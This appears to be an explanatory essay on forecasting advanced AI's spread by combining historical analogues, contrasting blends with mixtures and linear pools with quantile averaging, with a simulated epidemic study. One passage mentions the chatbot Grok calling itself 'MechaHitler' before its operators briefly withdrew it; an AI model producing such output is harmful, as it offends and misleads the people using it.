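# Blending or mixing historical analogues in forecasts of advanced AI

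## Two ways to combine past technologies in one forecast

Forecasts of how quickly advanced AI will spread, or how much it will change an economy, often start from the history of an earlier technology. Few forecasters trust a single precedent, so most use several and give each a weight. They can combine the weighted precedents in two ways, which can produce quite different forecasts even when the precedents and weights are the same.

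A forecaster might think that AI resembles both electricity and the internet. Factories took decades to make good use of electric power because owners had to rebuild their plants around it, while the internet reached most offices much faster. When asked which course AI will take, she answers "half one, half the other". She may mean that AI will spread at a speed somewhere between the two, or that it will follow one of the two courses and she considers them equally likely. A government can plan for one moderate pace of change if she means the first, but not if she means the second, because she then considers a moderate pace the least likely outcome.

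### Definitions

An analogue is a past technology or event whose history a forecaster uses to forecast AI. A trajectory is a record of how a measured quantity changes over time, such as the share of firms using a technology each year after its introduction. The forecaster gives each analogue a weight, a number between 0 and 1, and the weights sum to 1.

In a blend, the forecaster averages the analogues' values and expects AI to follow an intermediate course. Each analogue's weight is its share of the average. In a mixture, the forecaster expects AI to follow one of the analogues, and each analogue's weight is the probability that AI will follow it.

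In symbols, let f_i(t) be the value of analogue i's trajectory t years after its introduction, and let w_i be its weight. A blend is

f(t) = Σ w_i f_i(t)

and a mixture is

f(t) = f_I(t), where I = i with probability w_i.

The capital I stands for the analogue that AI turns out to follow. It does not depend on t, so AI follows the same analogue in every year. A blend has no such unknown, so once the forecaster has fixed the weights, the formula gives one number for each year.

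People confuse blends and mixtures partly because the mean of a mixture at any date equals the blend's value, Σ w_i f_i(t). A forecaster who uses a mixture but publishes only its mean therefore publishes the same number as one who uses the blend.

### An example with round numbers

Suppose, using invented figures, that ten years after introduction 20% of firms used the slow technology (electricity) and 70% used the fast one (the internet). The forecaster gives electricity a weight of 0.6 and the internet a weight of 0.4. Her blend is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 70, or 40% of firms. Her mixture is a 60% chance of 20% of firms and a 40% chance of 70%.

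This mixture is a probability distribution, which is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. Forecasters summarize a distribution with a few standard figures. The mean is the average of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The mode is the most probable outcome. A quantile is the value that the outcome has a stated probability of not exceeding, and for the median that probability is 50%.

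| Share of firms after ten years | Blend | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 40% | 40% |
| Median | 40% | 20% |
| Mode | 40% | 20% |
| 90% quantile | 40% | 70% |

A forecaster's central forecast, the single figure she reports as typical, therefore depends on whether she uses a blend or a mixture, unless she reports the mean. But the mean of this mixture is a value she thinks will not occur.

The tails of a distribution are the unlikely, extreme outcomes at either end. If the forecaster cut the internet's weight to 0.05, her mixture would still give a 5% chance that 70% of firms adopt AI within ten years. Her blend would be 22.5%, and a reader could not tell from that figure that she had considered rapid adoption.

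Even an AI that followed electricity's course would not match it to the percentage point, so real forecasts combine whole distributions instead of single numbers. Forecasters have formal pooling rules for doing this.

### What a weight means

A forecaster who uses a blend weight of 0.6 is making a claim about AI itself. The claim would be literally true if 60% of firms had to reorganise their work before AI was useful to them, while the other 40% only had to open an account. Each group would follow its own precedent, and the total would follow the weighted average. With better data, she could measure the 0.6 more precisely, but she would have no reason to expect it to move towards 0 or 1.

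Data on AI alone can show that a blend weight is wrong. If the share of firms after ten years is 35%, a weight of 0.6 was wrong, but 0.7 would have fitted. This miss doesn't rule out blending, because some weight fits any share from 20% to 70% at a single date. The forecaster also has to check whether one weight fits all the dates. A share below 20% or above 70% would rule out every blend of these two analogues, because a weighted average always lies within the range of the values it averages.

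In a mixture, the forecaster thinks that AI will follow one analogue's course, and a weight of 0.6 on electricity means that, given her evidence, she thinks electricity's course is 60% likely. An outcome of 22% would be close to what one of her analogues implied. An outcome of 40% would fit the blend but count against the mixture, since both analogues would have missed. One outcome is little evidence of whether the right weight was 0.6 or 0.4. The usual test is whether, across many forecasts, the events she called 60% likely happen about 60% of the time. AI will take its course only once, so the test has to rely on her record on other questions. She revises the weights as evidence arrives, and if one analogue keeps fitting better, its weight moves towards 1.

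*Statistical Models for Partial Membership* (Heller, Williamson and Ghahramani, 2008) makes the same distinction between partial membership, which corresponds to a blend, and uncertain membership, which corresponds to a mixture. It gives the example that knowing someone is partly Asian and partly European is very different from not knowing the person's ethnic background. A DNA test could remove the uncertainty without changing the person's ancestry.

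The same paper gives an example in which percentages can have either meaning. If a population is 75% "White British" and 25% "Pakistani", every individual may have three quarters of one ancestry and one quarter of the other, or three quarters of the individuals may belong wholly to one group and the rest wholly to the other. Heller and colleagues' model has a parameter that runs between these two situations. As it approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary mixture, and as it grows without limit, every individual ends up with the same blend. Intermediate values have a counterpart in forecasting, where someone may believe that AI will follow a blend of its precedents but be unsure of the proportions.

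Gruhl and Erosheva (2014) use "mixture" both when each individual belongs to one subpopulation (a population-level mixture) and when each belongs to several at once (an individual-level mixture). Here "mixture" means only the first kind, in which AI follows exactly one analogue.

### Reference classes and the outside view

A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to the current one to guide a forecast. A forecaster takes an outside view by predicting from the results of those cases, and an inside view by predicting from the details of how this particular thing works. Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006) describes the outside view on a project as based on the actual performance of comparable projects. Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist whose research underlies the method, gives an everyday example in the McKinsey Quarterly. Someone guessing the height of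 an unknown woman should start with the average for women in her city, then adjust it after learning that her son plays centre for his school's basketball team.

Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argue that decision makers strongly tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, and that the inside view makes their forecasts too optimistic. Forecasters of AI use historical analogues to counter this tendency. They also have little else to use for questions such as how many years pass between an invention and its effect on productivity, since AI's own record is short.

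Analogues for AI are nonetheless a weak form of reference class. Kokotajlo's *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) defines reference class forecasting, in the strict sense, as computing a probability from how often similar events occurred in similar situations. Kokotajlo complains that people have stretched "outside view" to cover many other practices, and recommends dropping the term. A weight of 0.6 on electricity rests on the forecaster's judgement of how closely AI resembles it, because nobody has observed enough technologies like AI to count how often they followed electricity's path.

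That judgement causes disputes. Muehlhauser's *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013) describes "reference class tennis", in which each side insists that its own class is the right one. He proposes using many reference classes and weighting them by relevance. A visitor choosing a restaurant in San Francisco, for instance, might combine online reviews, a friend's opinion and her own taste for Asian food.

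The advice is sound, but it leaves open what the weights mean when the technologies took very different courses. This is hardly a problem in the restaurant case, because each source carries some information about the same dinner. A reader commenting on the essay raised a similar question, asking what it could mean for more than one model to be correct, and guessed that the answer might be a process made up of several sub-processes. An economy in which some firms must reorganise and others need only subscribe would be such a process, and a blend would describe it well.

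CeSIA's *Forecasting*, a chapter of a textbook by the French Center for AI Safety, conflates blending and mixing. It recommends averaging three to five historical examples as a baseline. To estimate how long AI systems might take to go from safe to potentially dangerous capabilities, it suggests looking at language models, nuclear technology and the gene-editing method CRISPR. It then recommends mixture models for combining forecasts that disagree. In its example, one method gives 3 to 4 years between major breakthroughs, another gives 1.5 to 2 years, and the combined forecast is 2 to 3 years with wider intervals. But 2 to 3 years is exactly the gap between the two original ranges. A mixture would put most of its probability on either side of that gap and little inside it, so the combined forecast is much closer to a blend.

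The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is closer to a true mixture. It reports a survey in which a panel of AI experts rated the likely impact of AI by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, the experts gave 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, leaving about 30% for lower levels. These percentages are probabilities rather than shares, because AI can end up at only one level.

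Among experts who had also answered nine months earlier, the mean level was 8.06, very slightly above electricity. That figure alone doesn't show that the full distribution contains a 35% chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture. The mean is also doubtful because the step from credit cards to electricity may not be the same size as the step from electricity to agriculture. The survey covers only the size of AI's impact by one date, not the trajectory the experts expect.

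### The objection that AI is unlike its precedents

Critics of the whole approach hold that AI works by a different mechanism from every candidate on the list, so no weighting of electricity, the internet or anything else can be informative. Muehlhauser quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who makes a version of this argument. Yudkowsky grants that the outside view works best on problems "drawn from a barrel of causally similar problems". Where the underlying causes have changed, he thinks using it only leads to arguments about which past cases count as similar. He would rather reason loosely about the causes themselves and draw only conclusions that the evidence heavily favours. The economist Robin Hanson disagrees, because he thinks people invent new theories far too easily and should test them on familiar cases before applying them to remote questions. He adds that he never claimed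 there was one true analogy.

The end of the rise in single-processor speeds around 2004 is unclear evidence for the inside view. Understanding the mechanism helped engineers foresee the obstacles but did not give them a good forecast. Speeds had risen steadily for decades, and a forecaster relying on that record would have expected them to keep rising. They stopped for physical reasons that engineers understood, and Muehlhauser offers this as a success for reasoning from mechanism. A researcher who later checked the semiconductor industry's forecasts for him reported in the comments that the industry had identified the obstacles well ahead of time, with accurate dates. But the researcher found nobody who had predicted that progress would stop, and the industry's projections of processor frequency remained far too high until the 2007 edition.

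The objection is stronger for some questions than for others. Electricity could never have done all human intellectual work, so its failure to do so is poor evidence about whether AI will. Earlier technologies are better evidence about how fast firms will adopt AI, because that depends more on budgets, regulation and habit, which affected their adoption too. Even there, the precedents are open to dispute. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) argues that fear of small errors will not slow adoption for decades, because the most aggressive users will set the pace, not the most cautious. As evidence, it cites the millions of people who kept asking the chatbot Grok factual questions after it had called itself "MechaHitler" and its operators had briefly withdrawn it. The essay sets aside the tools that dominated debate in the 2010s, such as algorithms that predict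 reoffending, because it considers them very different from present language models. This is an argument about which cases resemble AI, so even people who regard AI as abnormal end up choosing analogues.

The best reply to the objection is that a forecaster can make that choice openly. If she writes down her analogues and weights, a critic can name a precedent she left out, or change a weight and see how far the forecast moves. The analogues may still be poor. If AI spreads faster than every technology on the list, any blend of those technologies, or any mixture limited to them, will be too slow. A mixture does let the forecaster set aside some probability for a course unlike any of the precedents, but she then has to say what that course might look like without a historical record.

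## Why equal weights give different forecasts

When each analogue supplies a distribution instead of a single number, a forecaster can average either the probabilities that the analogues give to each outcome or the outcomes that they give at each probability. With the same weights, the two methods produce forecasts with the same mean but usually different medians, spreads and tails.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging values

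Let F_i(x) be the probability, according to analogue i, that the outcome will be no greater than x. The linear pool is the weighted average of these probabilities:

F(x) = Σ w_i F_i(x)

To simulate a mixture, a forecaster picks one analogue at random, using the weights as probabilities, and then draws an outcome from that analogue's distribution. In *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, a guide to combining disease forecasts, Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026) accordingly interpret each weight as the probability that the corresponding distribution is the true one.

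Let Q_i(p) be analogue i's quantile for probability p. Quantile averaging takes the weighted average of these values:

Q(p) = Σ w_i Q_i(p)

Statisticians also call the result the Vincent average, after a biologist who worked on it in the early 1900s. It is a formal version of a blend. To simulate it, the forecaster draws p once, looks up that quantile in every analogue's distribution and averages the values. Every analogue contributes to every outcome, and their values are all high or all low together. If she thinks AI is made up of parts that can each develop faster or slower than expected, independently of the others, she needs an even narrower distribution, because a slow part will often offset a fast one.

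When each analogue supplies only one number, quantile averaging gives the simple blend and the linear pool gives the simple mixture. Some forecasters multiply distributions instead of averaging them, which leaves probability only where every distribution has some.

*Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) traces the two averages to different beliefs about why forecasts disagree. A forecaster who uses the pool treats the forecasts as alternative futures, so she keeps their disagreement. One who averages quantiles treats them as imperfect estimates of a single distribution, so she lets the high and low estimates offset each other. The second view gives her a reason to blend analogues even if AI is not literally a composite of them. If three historians gave different estimates of how fast American factories electrified,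 for example, it would be sensible to average them, because there was only one true rate.

Forecasters may also settle on a rule for combining forecasts by accident. Answers are easy to pool when a survey asks for the probability of each range of outcomes, and easy to average at each quantile when it asks for 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) note in *Forecast combinations*, a review of fifty years of research, that combinations of forecasts collected in different forms can have different properties.

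### The same mean and a different spread

Let μ_i be the mean of analogue i's distribution. The pool's mean is μ = Σ w_i μ_i, because a simulation of the pool draws from analogue i in a share w_i of its runs. Quantile averaging gives the same mean. A distribution's mean is the average of its quantiles over all p from 0 to 1, so averaging the quantiles also averages the means.

The variance of a distribution is the average squared distance of the outcome from the mean, and the standard deviation, written σ, is its square root. To find the pool's variance, start from the fact that the average of the squared outcome equals the variance plus the square of the mean. For analogue i that is σ_i² + μ_i², so for the pool it is Σ w_i (σ_i² + μ_i²). Subtracting μ² gives

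σ² = Σ w_i σ_i² + Σ w_i (μ_i − μ)²

The term Σ w_i σ_i² is the average uncertainty within each analogue's forecast, and Σ w_i (μ_i − μ)² measures how much the forecasts differ from one another. Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, point out that people usually combine forecasts because the sources are diverse, but that diversity also widens the combined forecast.

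Quantile averaging drops the disagreement. This is easiest to see when the analogues' distributions have the same shape and differ only in position and width, as normal distributions (bell curves) do. Each quantile is then μ_i + σ_i z(p), where z(p) is the quantile of a standard curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The weighted average is

Q(p) = μ + (Σ w_i σ_i) z(p)

so the standard deviation is the weighted average of the analogues' standard deviations. It stays the same however far apart their means are.

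Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, showed that the quantile average is never more dispersed than the pool, whatever the shapes of the analogues' distributions. The standard deviation of the quantile average is at most Σ w_i σ_i, with equality only when the shapes match. The square of an average is never more than the average of the squares, so the variance of the quantile average is at most Σ w_i σ_i². The pool's variance is that sum plus a term for disagreement among the analogues' means. The two variances are equal only if the analogues' distributions are identical.

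### An example with two normal distributions

Howerton and colleagues illustrate the difference with two equally weighted normal distributions, one with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and the other with a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 5. These could represent forecasts from two analogues, A and B, of the number of months until half of all firms use AI.

The linear pool averages the two forecasts' probabilities at each value. A gives a 93.3% chance that firms will get there within 115 months and B gives 15.9%, so the pool gives 54.6%. The quantile average uses the mean of the two forecasts' values at each probability. A's 90% quantile is 112.8 months and B's is 126.4, so the average is 119.6 months. Repeating this at every probability produces a normal distribution with a mean of 110 months and a standard deviation of 7.5 months.

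| | Linear pool | Quantile average |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 110 months | 110 months |
| Median | 113.3 months | 110 months |
| Standard deviation | 12.7 months | 7.5 months |
| Chance of less than 85 months | 3.3% | 0.04% |
| Chance of 105 to 115 months | 20% | 50% |
| Chance of more than 130 months | 1.2% | 0.4% |

The pool's variance is 162.5, of which 62.5 comes from the analogues' own uncertainty and 100 from their disagreement. Its distribution has one peak near 100 months and another, about twice as high, near 120, with a shallow dip between them. The quantile average has a single peak at 110 months.

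Howerton and colleagues also give a general formula in which the variance of the quantile average, for normal distributions and similar families, equals the average of the variances. This holds only when the analogues are equally uncertain. They are not in this example, so the formula would give a standard deviation of 7.9 instead of the correct 7.5 in the paper's own figure.

The two forecasts differ more when the analogues' means are further apart. If B's mean were 200 months, the pool's standard deviation would be about 51 months. The quantile average would still have a standard deviation of 7.5 months, and its mean would be 150 months, which is practically impossible under either analogue.

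### The tails

The two forecasts differ most in relative terms at the extremes. The pool gives about a 1 in 30 chance that half of firms will use AI within 85 months, while the quantile average gives about 1 in 2,300. Nearly all of the pool's 3.3% comes from A, which gives that outcome a 6.7% chance.

This happens because the pool gives an outcome at least the probability that any one analogue gives it, multiplied by that analogue's weight. An analogue with a weight of 0.05 that makes a disaster 40% likely therefore adds 2 percentage points to the pooled probability, even if every other analogue gives it zero probability. Quantile averaging does not guarantee this minimum. It averages the analogue's extreme values with less extreme values from the others, which can leave almost no probability beyond the threshold.

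In *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression*, Fakoor, Kim and colleagues (2021) compare pooling with quantile averaging for two distributions, one with a much thinner upper tail than the other. The pool's upper tail shrinks at the same rate as the thicker tail. The quantile average's upper tail shrinks faster, under a mild condition on the thicker one. For questions with much uncertainty about extreme events, they would let the weights differ between the centre and the tails, so that data can determine how thick the tails should be, rather than assume that thicker is always better. They tested methods of this kind on 34 data sets, each with many past outcomes to learn from, whereas a forecaster with three or four historical analogues for AI has no comparable data.

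### Levels, logarithms and dates

A forecaster who blends analogues must also choose a scale of measurement. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a fast technology spread to another 10% of all firms each year and a slow one to another 2%, until every firm had it. The fast technology reached half of firms in year 5 and the slow one in year 25. A mixture at equal weights gives each date a 50% chance.

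To blend the two, the forecaster might average the dates, which gives year 15. Or she might average the shares of firms in each year. The average share rises by 6 points a year at first, so it reaches half of firms after 8.3 years. The average of the dates describes steady growth that ends in year 30. The average of the shares climbs to 60% by year 10, when the fast technology has reached every firm. It then gains 1 point a year until year 50, although neither precedent slowed down in that way.

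The mixture avoids this problem because it averages the probabilities of events, and an event is the same on every scale. If adoption only rises, "at least half of firms have AI in year 10" and "adoption reaches half of firms by year 10" are the same event. A forecaster can therefore pool dates directly. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) does this for weather by averaging two sources' probabilities that an event has happened by each date.

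Logarithms cause the same problem for a blend. Forecasters often use them for quantities that grow by multiplication, because equal steps on a logarithmic scale are equal percentage changes. In the example of electricity and the internet, the blend was 40% of firms. It falls to 33% if the forecaster averages the logarithms of 20% and 70% and converts back, and to 38% if she averages the logarithms of the odds, a common choice for shares because it keeps them between 0 and 100%. The mixture's outcomes are still 20% and 70%, with the same probabilities.

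Let g be an increasing function that converts the quantity to the new scale. Averaging the quantiles Q_i(p) on that scale and converting back gives g⁻¹(Σ w_i g(Q_i(p))). This equals Σ w_i Q_i(p) for all analogues and weights only if g is a straight line, as it is when converting kilometres to miles but not when taking logarithms. The pool gives the same probability on either scale, because g(X) ≤ g(x) exactly when X ≤ x.

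The choice of scale also affects the shape of a blended distribution. Fakoor and colleagues cite a 1980 proof that averaging quantiles gives a distribution in the same family only if the family's members differ solely in position and width. Normal distributions meet this condition, but lognormal distributions, whose logarithms are normal, do not. A forecaster who averages lognormal quantiles on a log scale gets another lognormal distribution, but one who averages the original values generally does not.

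A forecaster can convert a mixture's median and other quantiles directly from one scale to another, but not its mean. In the example of the fast and slow technologies, the mean date for reaching half of firms is year 15, but the mean share of firms reaches half after 8.3 years. A forecaster who reports only the mean therefore has to choose a scale.

Whether to average shares or dates should depend on the forecaster's reason for blending. If some firms have to reorganise before using AI and others only have to subscribe, total adoption is the sum of the two groups, so she should average shares. If she has several noisy estimates of one date, she should average dates. If she has no reason to prefer either, the gap between year 15 and year 8 is a fair measure of how much her blend leaves undecided.

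### Growth, thresholds and Jensen's inequality

Often the forecaster needs something that depends on the quantity she has averaged, such as the size of an economy after decades of growth. Jensen's inequality concerns such cases. If a function g curves upward, then

Σ w_i g(x_i) ≥ g(Σ w_i x_i)

so the average of the results is at least as large as the result of the average. If the function curves downward, the inequality reverses.

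Because growth compounds, a mixture of two growth rates gives a higher mean forecast over many years than a blend of them. Suppose one analogue implies growth of 2% a year and another 10%, with equal weights. After 30 years, the economy will be 1.8 times its original size on the slow course and 17.4 times on the fast one, so the mixture's mean is 9.6 times. The blend grows at 6% a year and reaches only 5.7 times. The two forecasts have the same mean growth rate, but the fast course makes up a growing share of the mixture's mean size. Steady growth of about 7.8% a year would produce the mixture's mean after 30 years, and that equivalent rate approaches 10% as the period lengthens.

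The effect is less predictable when a decision depends on a threshold, because a blend can either understate or exaggerate the risk. Suppose a government needs a new retraining programme only if more than 60% of firms adopt AI. If the two possible outcomes are 20% and 70%, with a 40% chance of the higher one, the mixture gives a 40% chance that the government will need the programme. The blend is 40% of firms, so the programme looks unnecessary. If the threshold is 30% of firms instead, the blend makes the programme look certain to be needed, while the mixture still gives a 40% chance. The quantile average of the normal distributions also exaggerates the risk, with a 91% chance of more than 100 months, compared with 75% in the pool.

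The loss from planning for the wrong date can also grow faster than the error. Suppose a planner prepares for the common mean of 110 months, and her loss is proportional to the square of the error. Her expected loss is then proportional to the variance, which is 162.5 in the pool and 56.25 in the quantile average. She would expect to lose almost three times as much under the pool, and would have more reason to pay for a plan that she could change later. If her losses or gains were proportional to the outcome instead, only the mean would matter, so the choice of rule would make no difference.

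### Calibration, sharpness and a fault of the linear pool

Statisticians judge forecast distributions by calibration and sharpness. A forecaster is calibrated if outcomes fall below her 10% quantiles about 10% of the time, below her medians about half the time, and so on. Her forecasts are sharp if they are narrow. The usual aim is to be as sharp as possible while remaining calibrated. Someone who forecasts each day's temperature from the historical distribution for that date may be calibrated, but a meteorologist who also uses today's weather can be calibrated and sharper.

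To check calibration, a statistician records the cumulative probability that each past forecast gave to the value that occurred. For a calibrated forecaster, these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The probabilities cluster around 0.5 if her distributions are too wide, and pile up near 0 and 1 if her distributions are too narrow.

A linear pool, or weighted average, of two different calibrated density forecasts is never calibrated. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) cites Hora's 2004 proof of this and shows that pooling tends to increase dispersion, so the combined forecast tends to be too wide.

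A simplified version of an example in Krüger (2026), *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, shows why. An outcome is the sum of three independent parts, each normal with mean 0 and variance 1. One forecaster has seen the first part, another has seen the second, and nobody has seen the third. Each forecasts a mean equal to the part she has seen and a variance of 2 to cover the two parts she hasn't, and each is perfectly calibrated. Someone then combines their forecasts with equal weights.

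| Forecast | Average variance it implies | Actual mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Either forecaster alone | 2 | 2 |
| Linear pool | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Quantile average | 2 | 1.5 |
| Someone who has seen both parts | 1 | 1 |

Combining the forecasts makes the central forecast more accurate because the forecasters' errors partly cancel. But the pool has a larger variance than either forecast because their disagreement adds to it. Here the disagreement averages 0.5, so it raises the pool's implied variance by 0.5 and lowers its actual error by 0.5. Krüger proves more generally that, for a wide class of scoring methods, the gap between the pool's implied and actual error is twice the expected disagreement.

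The quantile average is closer to the truth but still too wide, and Krüger shows that it isn't calibrated in general either. The best forecaster in the table adds the two known parts together instead of averaging. To do this, she has to know what each forecaster had seen as well as what each predicted.

This fault matters less for a mixture of analogues. In the example, each forecaster was right about a different part of the same outcome. In a mixture, AI follows one analogue, and the distributions based on the others are wrong. If the list includes the true course and the weights are the right probabilities, the linear pool is the distribution of the outcome, so its width is correct. Wu and Griffin call a set of models complete when it includes the one that generated the data. The theorem applies instead to someone like Muehlhauser's restaurant-goer, whose sources all concern the same dinner.

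### When a wide forecast helps

The pool's extra width can also correct for overconfidence. Suppose the two forecasters in the example each report a variance of 1 instead of 2. The pool then has an average variance of 1 + 0.5, or 1.5, which matches its actual error. The quantile average has a variance of 1 and is too narrow. Gneiting and Ranjan suggest that this partly explains the pool's long success in practice, where the forecasts that people combine are often too narrow.

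Shandross and colleagues report that simple linear pools of short-term disease forecasts tend to give intervals that are too wide. But for longer-term COVID-19 forecasts, where the individual models were more overconfident, a linear pool that dropped extreme values performed best.

Studies of human forecasters disagree about which rule does better. Lichtendahl and colleagues compared the two on forecasts of output growth and inflation from the American Survey of Professional Forecasters. Quantile averaging did better even when the equal-weight pool was overconfident, which is surprising because quantile averaging made the forecast even narrower. In *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, Cooke (2022) found the reverse in 49 studies that asked experts to judge uncertain quantities. A test at the 5% level rejected the quantile average as statistically inaccurate in 28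 of them. It rejected the equal-weight pool in 2, about as many as chance would produce if the pool were accurate.

The two results do not directly contradict each other, since Cooke tested statistical accuracy and also found that quantile averages were the most informative. A narrow forecast can earn a good overall score and still miss too often. AI forecasts are probably more like those in Cooke's studies than like forecasts of next year's inflation, because people forecasting AI get little feedback on whether their ranges are too narrow. That favours the pool, but it relies on a guess about how overconfident they are. A forecaster may not need to use one rule for the whole distribution. *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining* reports that averaging probabilities can work better in one part and averaging quantiles in another.

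Statisticians can adjust the pool's width if they have enough past forecasts. The beta-transformed linear pool passes the pool's cumulative probabilities through an adjustable curve, which narrows the distribution if past outcomes have clustered too near the middle. Gneiting and Ranjan applied such corrections to share returns and to daily temperatures at Seattle-Tacoma Airport. Wu and Griffin let the correction change over time and tested it on nine exchange rates and US inflation. Markets and weather stations supply new outcomes every day, but a thirty-year forecast of AI's course has no comparable record for estimating the curve.

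Howerton and colleagues recommend trimming when no record is available, which means removing the most extreme probabilities at each value before averaging. Dropping one forecast loses 2% of the information when there are fifty, but 20% when there are five. In a set of historical analogues, the most extreme one may be the only precedent for very fast or very harmful change, and a forecaster who trims it assumes that AI will not follow it.

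## A simulated epidemic in which the truth is known

Advanced AI will be developed only once, and by the time we know the outcome, it will be too late to choose between pooling probabilities and averaging quantiles. Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they project a disease months ahead under assumptions that may never come true, such as the arrival of a new variant. Howerton and colleagues dealt with it by simulating an outbreak. They wrote the rules of the disease, so they knew the truth in every run and could count how often each method gave the better forecast.

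### Four models of one outbreak

The simulated population has 1,000 people, all of whom can catch the disease at the start. Those who catch it recover after about a week and are then immune. Immunity is permanent in one version of the disease and lasts 26 weeks on average in the other.

Four models forecast the total number of infections over 52 weeks and the peak, which is the largest number of new infections in any one of those weeks. The models use different transmission rates. Because an infection lasts about a week, a rate of 1.2 means each infected person infects about 1.2 others while nearly everyone is still susceptible. In the most important version of the experiment, the models also use different assumptions about immunity.

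| Model | Average transmission rate | Does immunity wane? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | No |
| B | 1.4 | Yes |
| C | 1.6 | No |
| D | 1.8 | Yes |

For comparison, the researchers ran one version in which all four models assumed permanent immunity and another in which all four assigned equal probability to permanent and waning immunity.

Each model produced a distribution from 100,000 runs. The transmission rate varied around the model's average from run to run, and chance determined how many people caught the disease each week. The researchers then combined the four distributions with equal weights, once by linear pooling and once by quantile averaging.

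To test the two combined forecasts, they set up ten possible futures. The true transmission rate was one of the four models' averages or the mean of all four, 1.5, and immunity either waned or did not. They simulated 1,000 outbreaks in each future and scored both forecasts against every outbreak.

### How the forecasts were scored

The score was the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. If F(x) is the forecast probability of an outcome no greater than x, and z is the actual outcome, then

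CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1(x ≥ z))² dx

The term 1(x ≥ z) is 0 below the actual outcome and 1 at or above it. It is the forecast of someone who already knew the outcome. The CRPS squares the gap between the two forecasts at each value of x and adds up the results. A perfect forecast scores 0, and higher scores are worse. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS is the distance between that number and the outcome.

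Suppose a disease will cause either 750 or 1,750 infections, with equal probability. A mixture gives each total a 50% chance, while a blend predicts 1,250.

| Actual total | Mixture's score | Blend's score |
|---|---|---|
| 750 | 250 | 500 |
| 1,250 | 250 | 0 |
| 1,750 | 250 | 500 |

Between 750 and 1,750, the mixture's cumulative probability is 0.5, which is equally far from 0 and 1, so the mixture scores 0.5² × 1,000, or 250, wherever the outcome falls in that range. The blend scores better if the outcome is within 250 of the midpoint. The wider forecast therefore doesn't automatically get a better CRPS, and which forecast does better depends on how often outcomes fall near the middle.

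### Total infections

If immunity is permanent, there can be at most 1,000 infections, because nobody catches the disease twice. If immunity wanes, the disease will probably either die out after the first wave, with 500 to 1,000 infections, or persist and cause 1,500 to 2,000 within the year.

When the models disagreed about immunity, the linear pool had a peak in each of these ranges. Quantile averaging also had two peaks, but the upper one was between 1,000 and 1,500 infections, because at the upper quantiles it averaged totals below 1,000 from the models with permanent immunity and totals of perhaps 1,750 from the models with waning immunity. Totals in that range are unlikely whether or not immunity wanes. The linear pool scored better in 84% of the simulated observations.

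The two methods gave similar forecasts when all four models assumed permanent immunity. The forecasts were also similar when every model gave permanent and waning immunity equal chances, even though the two possible results were just as far apart. In that case, each model's lower quantiles were low totals and its upper quantiles were high totals, so quantile averaging mostly combined similar totals. Quantile averaging moved the upper peak only when some models allowed for waning immunity and others ruled it out.

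If a forecaster thinks strict regulation might slow AI whichever precedent AI follows, she can include that possibility in every analogue's distribution, with about the same probability. Both methods will then largely preserve it.

### Peak infections

Waning immunity has little effect on the peak, because the largest wave comes first, before people have lost their immunity. The models therefore differed mainly in the transmission rate. Both methods centred the forecast in about the same place, but quantile averaging gave a narrower distribution and scored better in 54% of observations.

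Quantile averaging's advantage came almost entirely from the two futures in which the true transmission rate was the mean of the models' rates, where it scored better 71% of the time. Since it scored better 54% of the time overall, it must have done so about 50% of the time in the other eight futures, in which one model had the true rate. It probably did that well in those eight because two of the models' rates, 1.4 and 1.6, are close to the mean.

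These percentages are how often each method won, regardless of margin, so a method could win narrowly most of the time and lose heavily the rest of the time. They also depend on the choice of futures, since the researchers counted all ten equally. More futures near the models' mean would have favoured quantile averaging.

### Trimming an outlier

Howerton and colleagues also added a fifth model with an average transmission rate of 2.4, well above the true rate in all ten futures. It raised both combined forecasts of the peak and widened the linear pool, but hardly changed the width of the quantile average.

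The researchers then trimmed the highest and lowest of the five cumulative probabilities at each number of infections. A model that was extreme in one part of the range could therefore still contribute elsewhere. A simpler kind of trimming removes a model's whole forecast if its mean is extreme.

For the peak, the trimmed pool scored better than the untrimmed pool in 69% of observations, but quantile averaging still gave the best forecast most often, in 30% of observations with trimming and 29% without. For total infections, pooling gave the best forecast most often, with the trimmed pool best in 44% of observations and the untrimmed pool in 26%.

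The experiment could hardly have shown trimming to be harmful, because the outlier was wrong in every simulated future. If the true rate had been 2.4, trimming would have removed much of the best model's contribution. Howerton and colleagues suggest considering why a forecast is extreme, since the cause may be a technical error or a real scientific disagreement. Similarly, a forecaster using historical analogues has good reason to trim a technology that seems to have spread unusually fast only because a survey miscounted its users, but she should keep it if it really did spread that fast.

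Forecasters can also trim from the middle, which widens the combined forecast and is useful when the models are overconfident and close together. Trimming everything except the middle value gives the median. Taylor and Meng (2023) show in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* that with an odd number of forecasts, the median of the probabilities and the median of the quantiles give the same distribution. A forecaster who uses the median therefore doesn't have to choose between combining probabilities and combining quantiles. But if two of her three analogues are slow and one is fast, the fast one will have little effect on the median.

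### Which disagreements to keep

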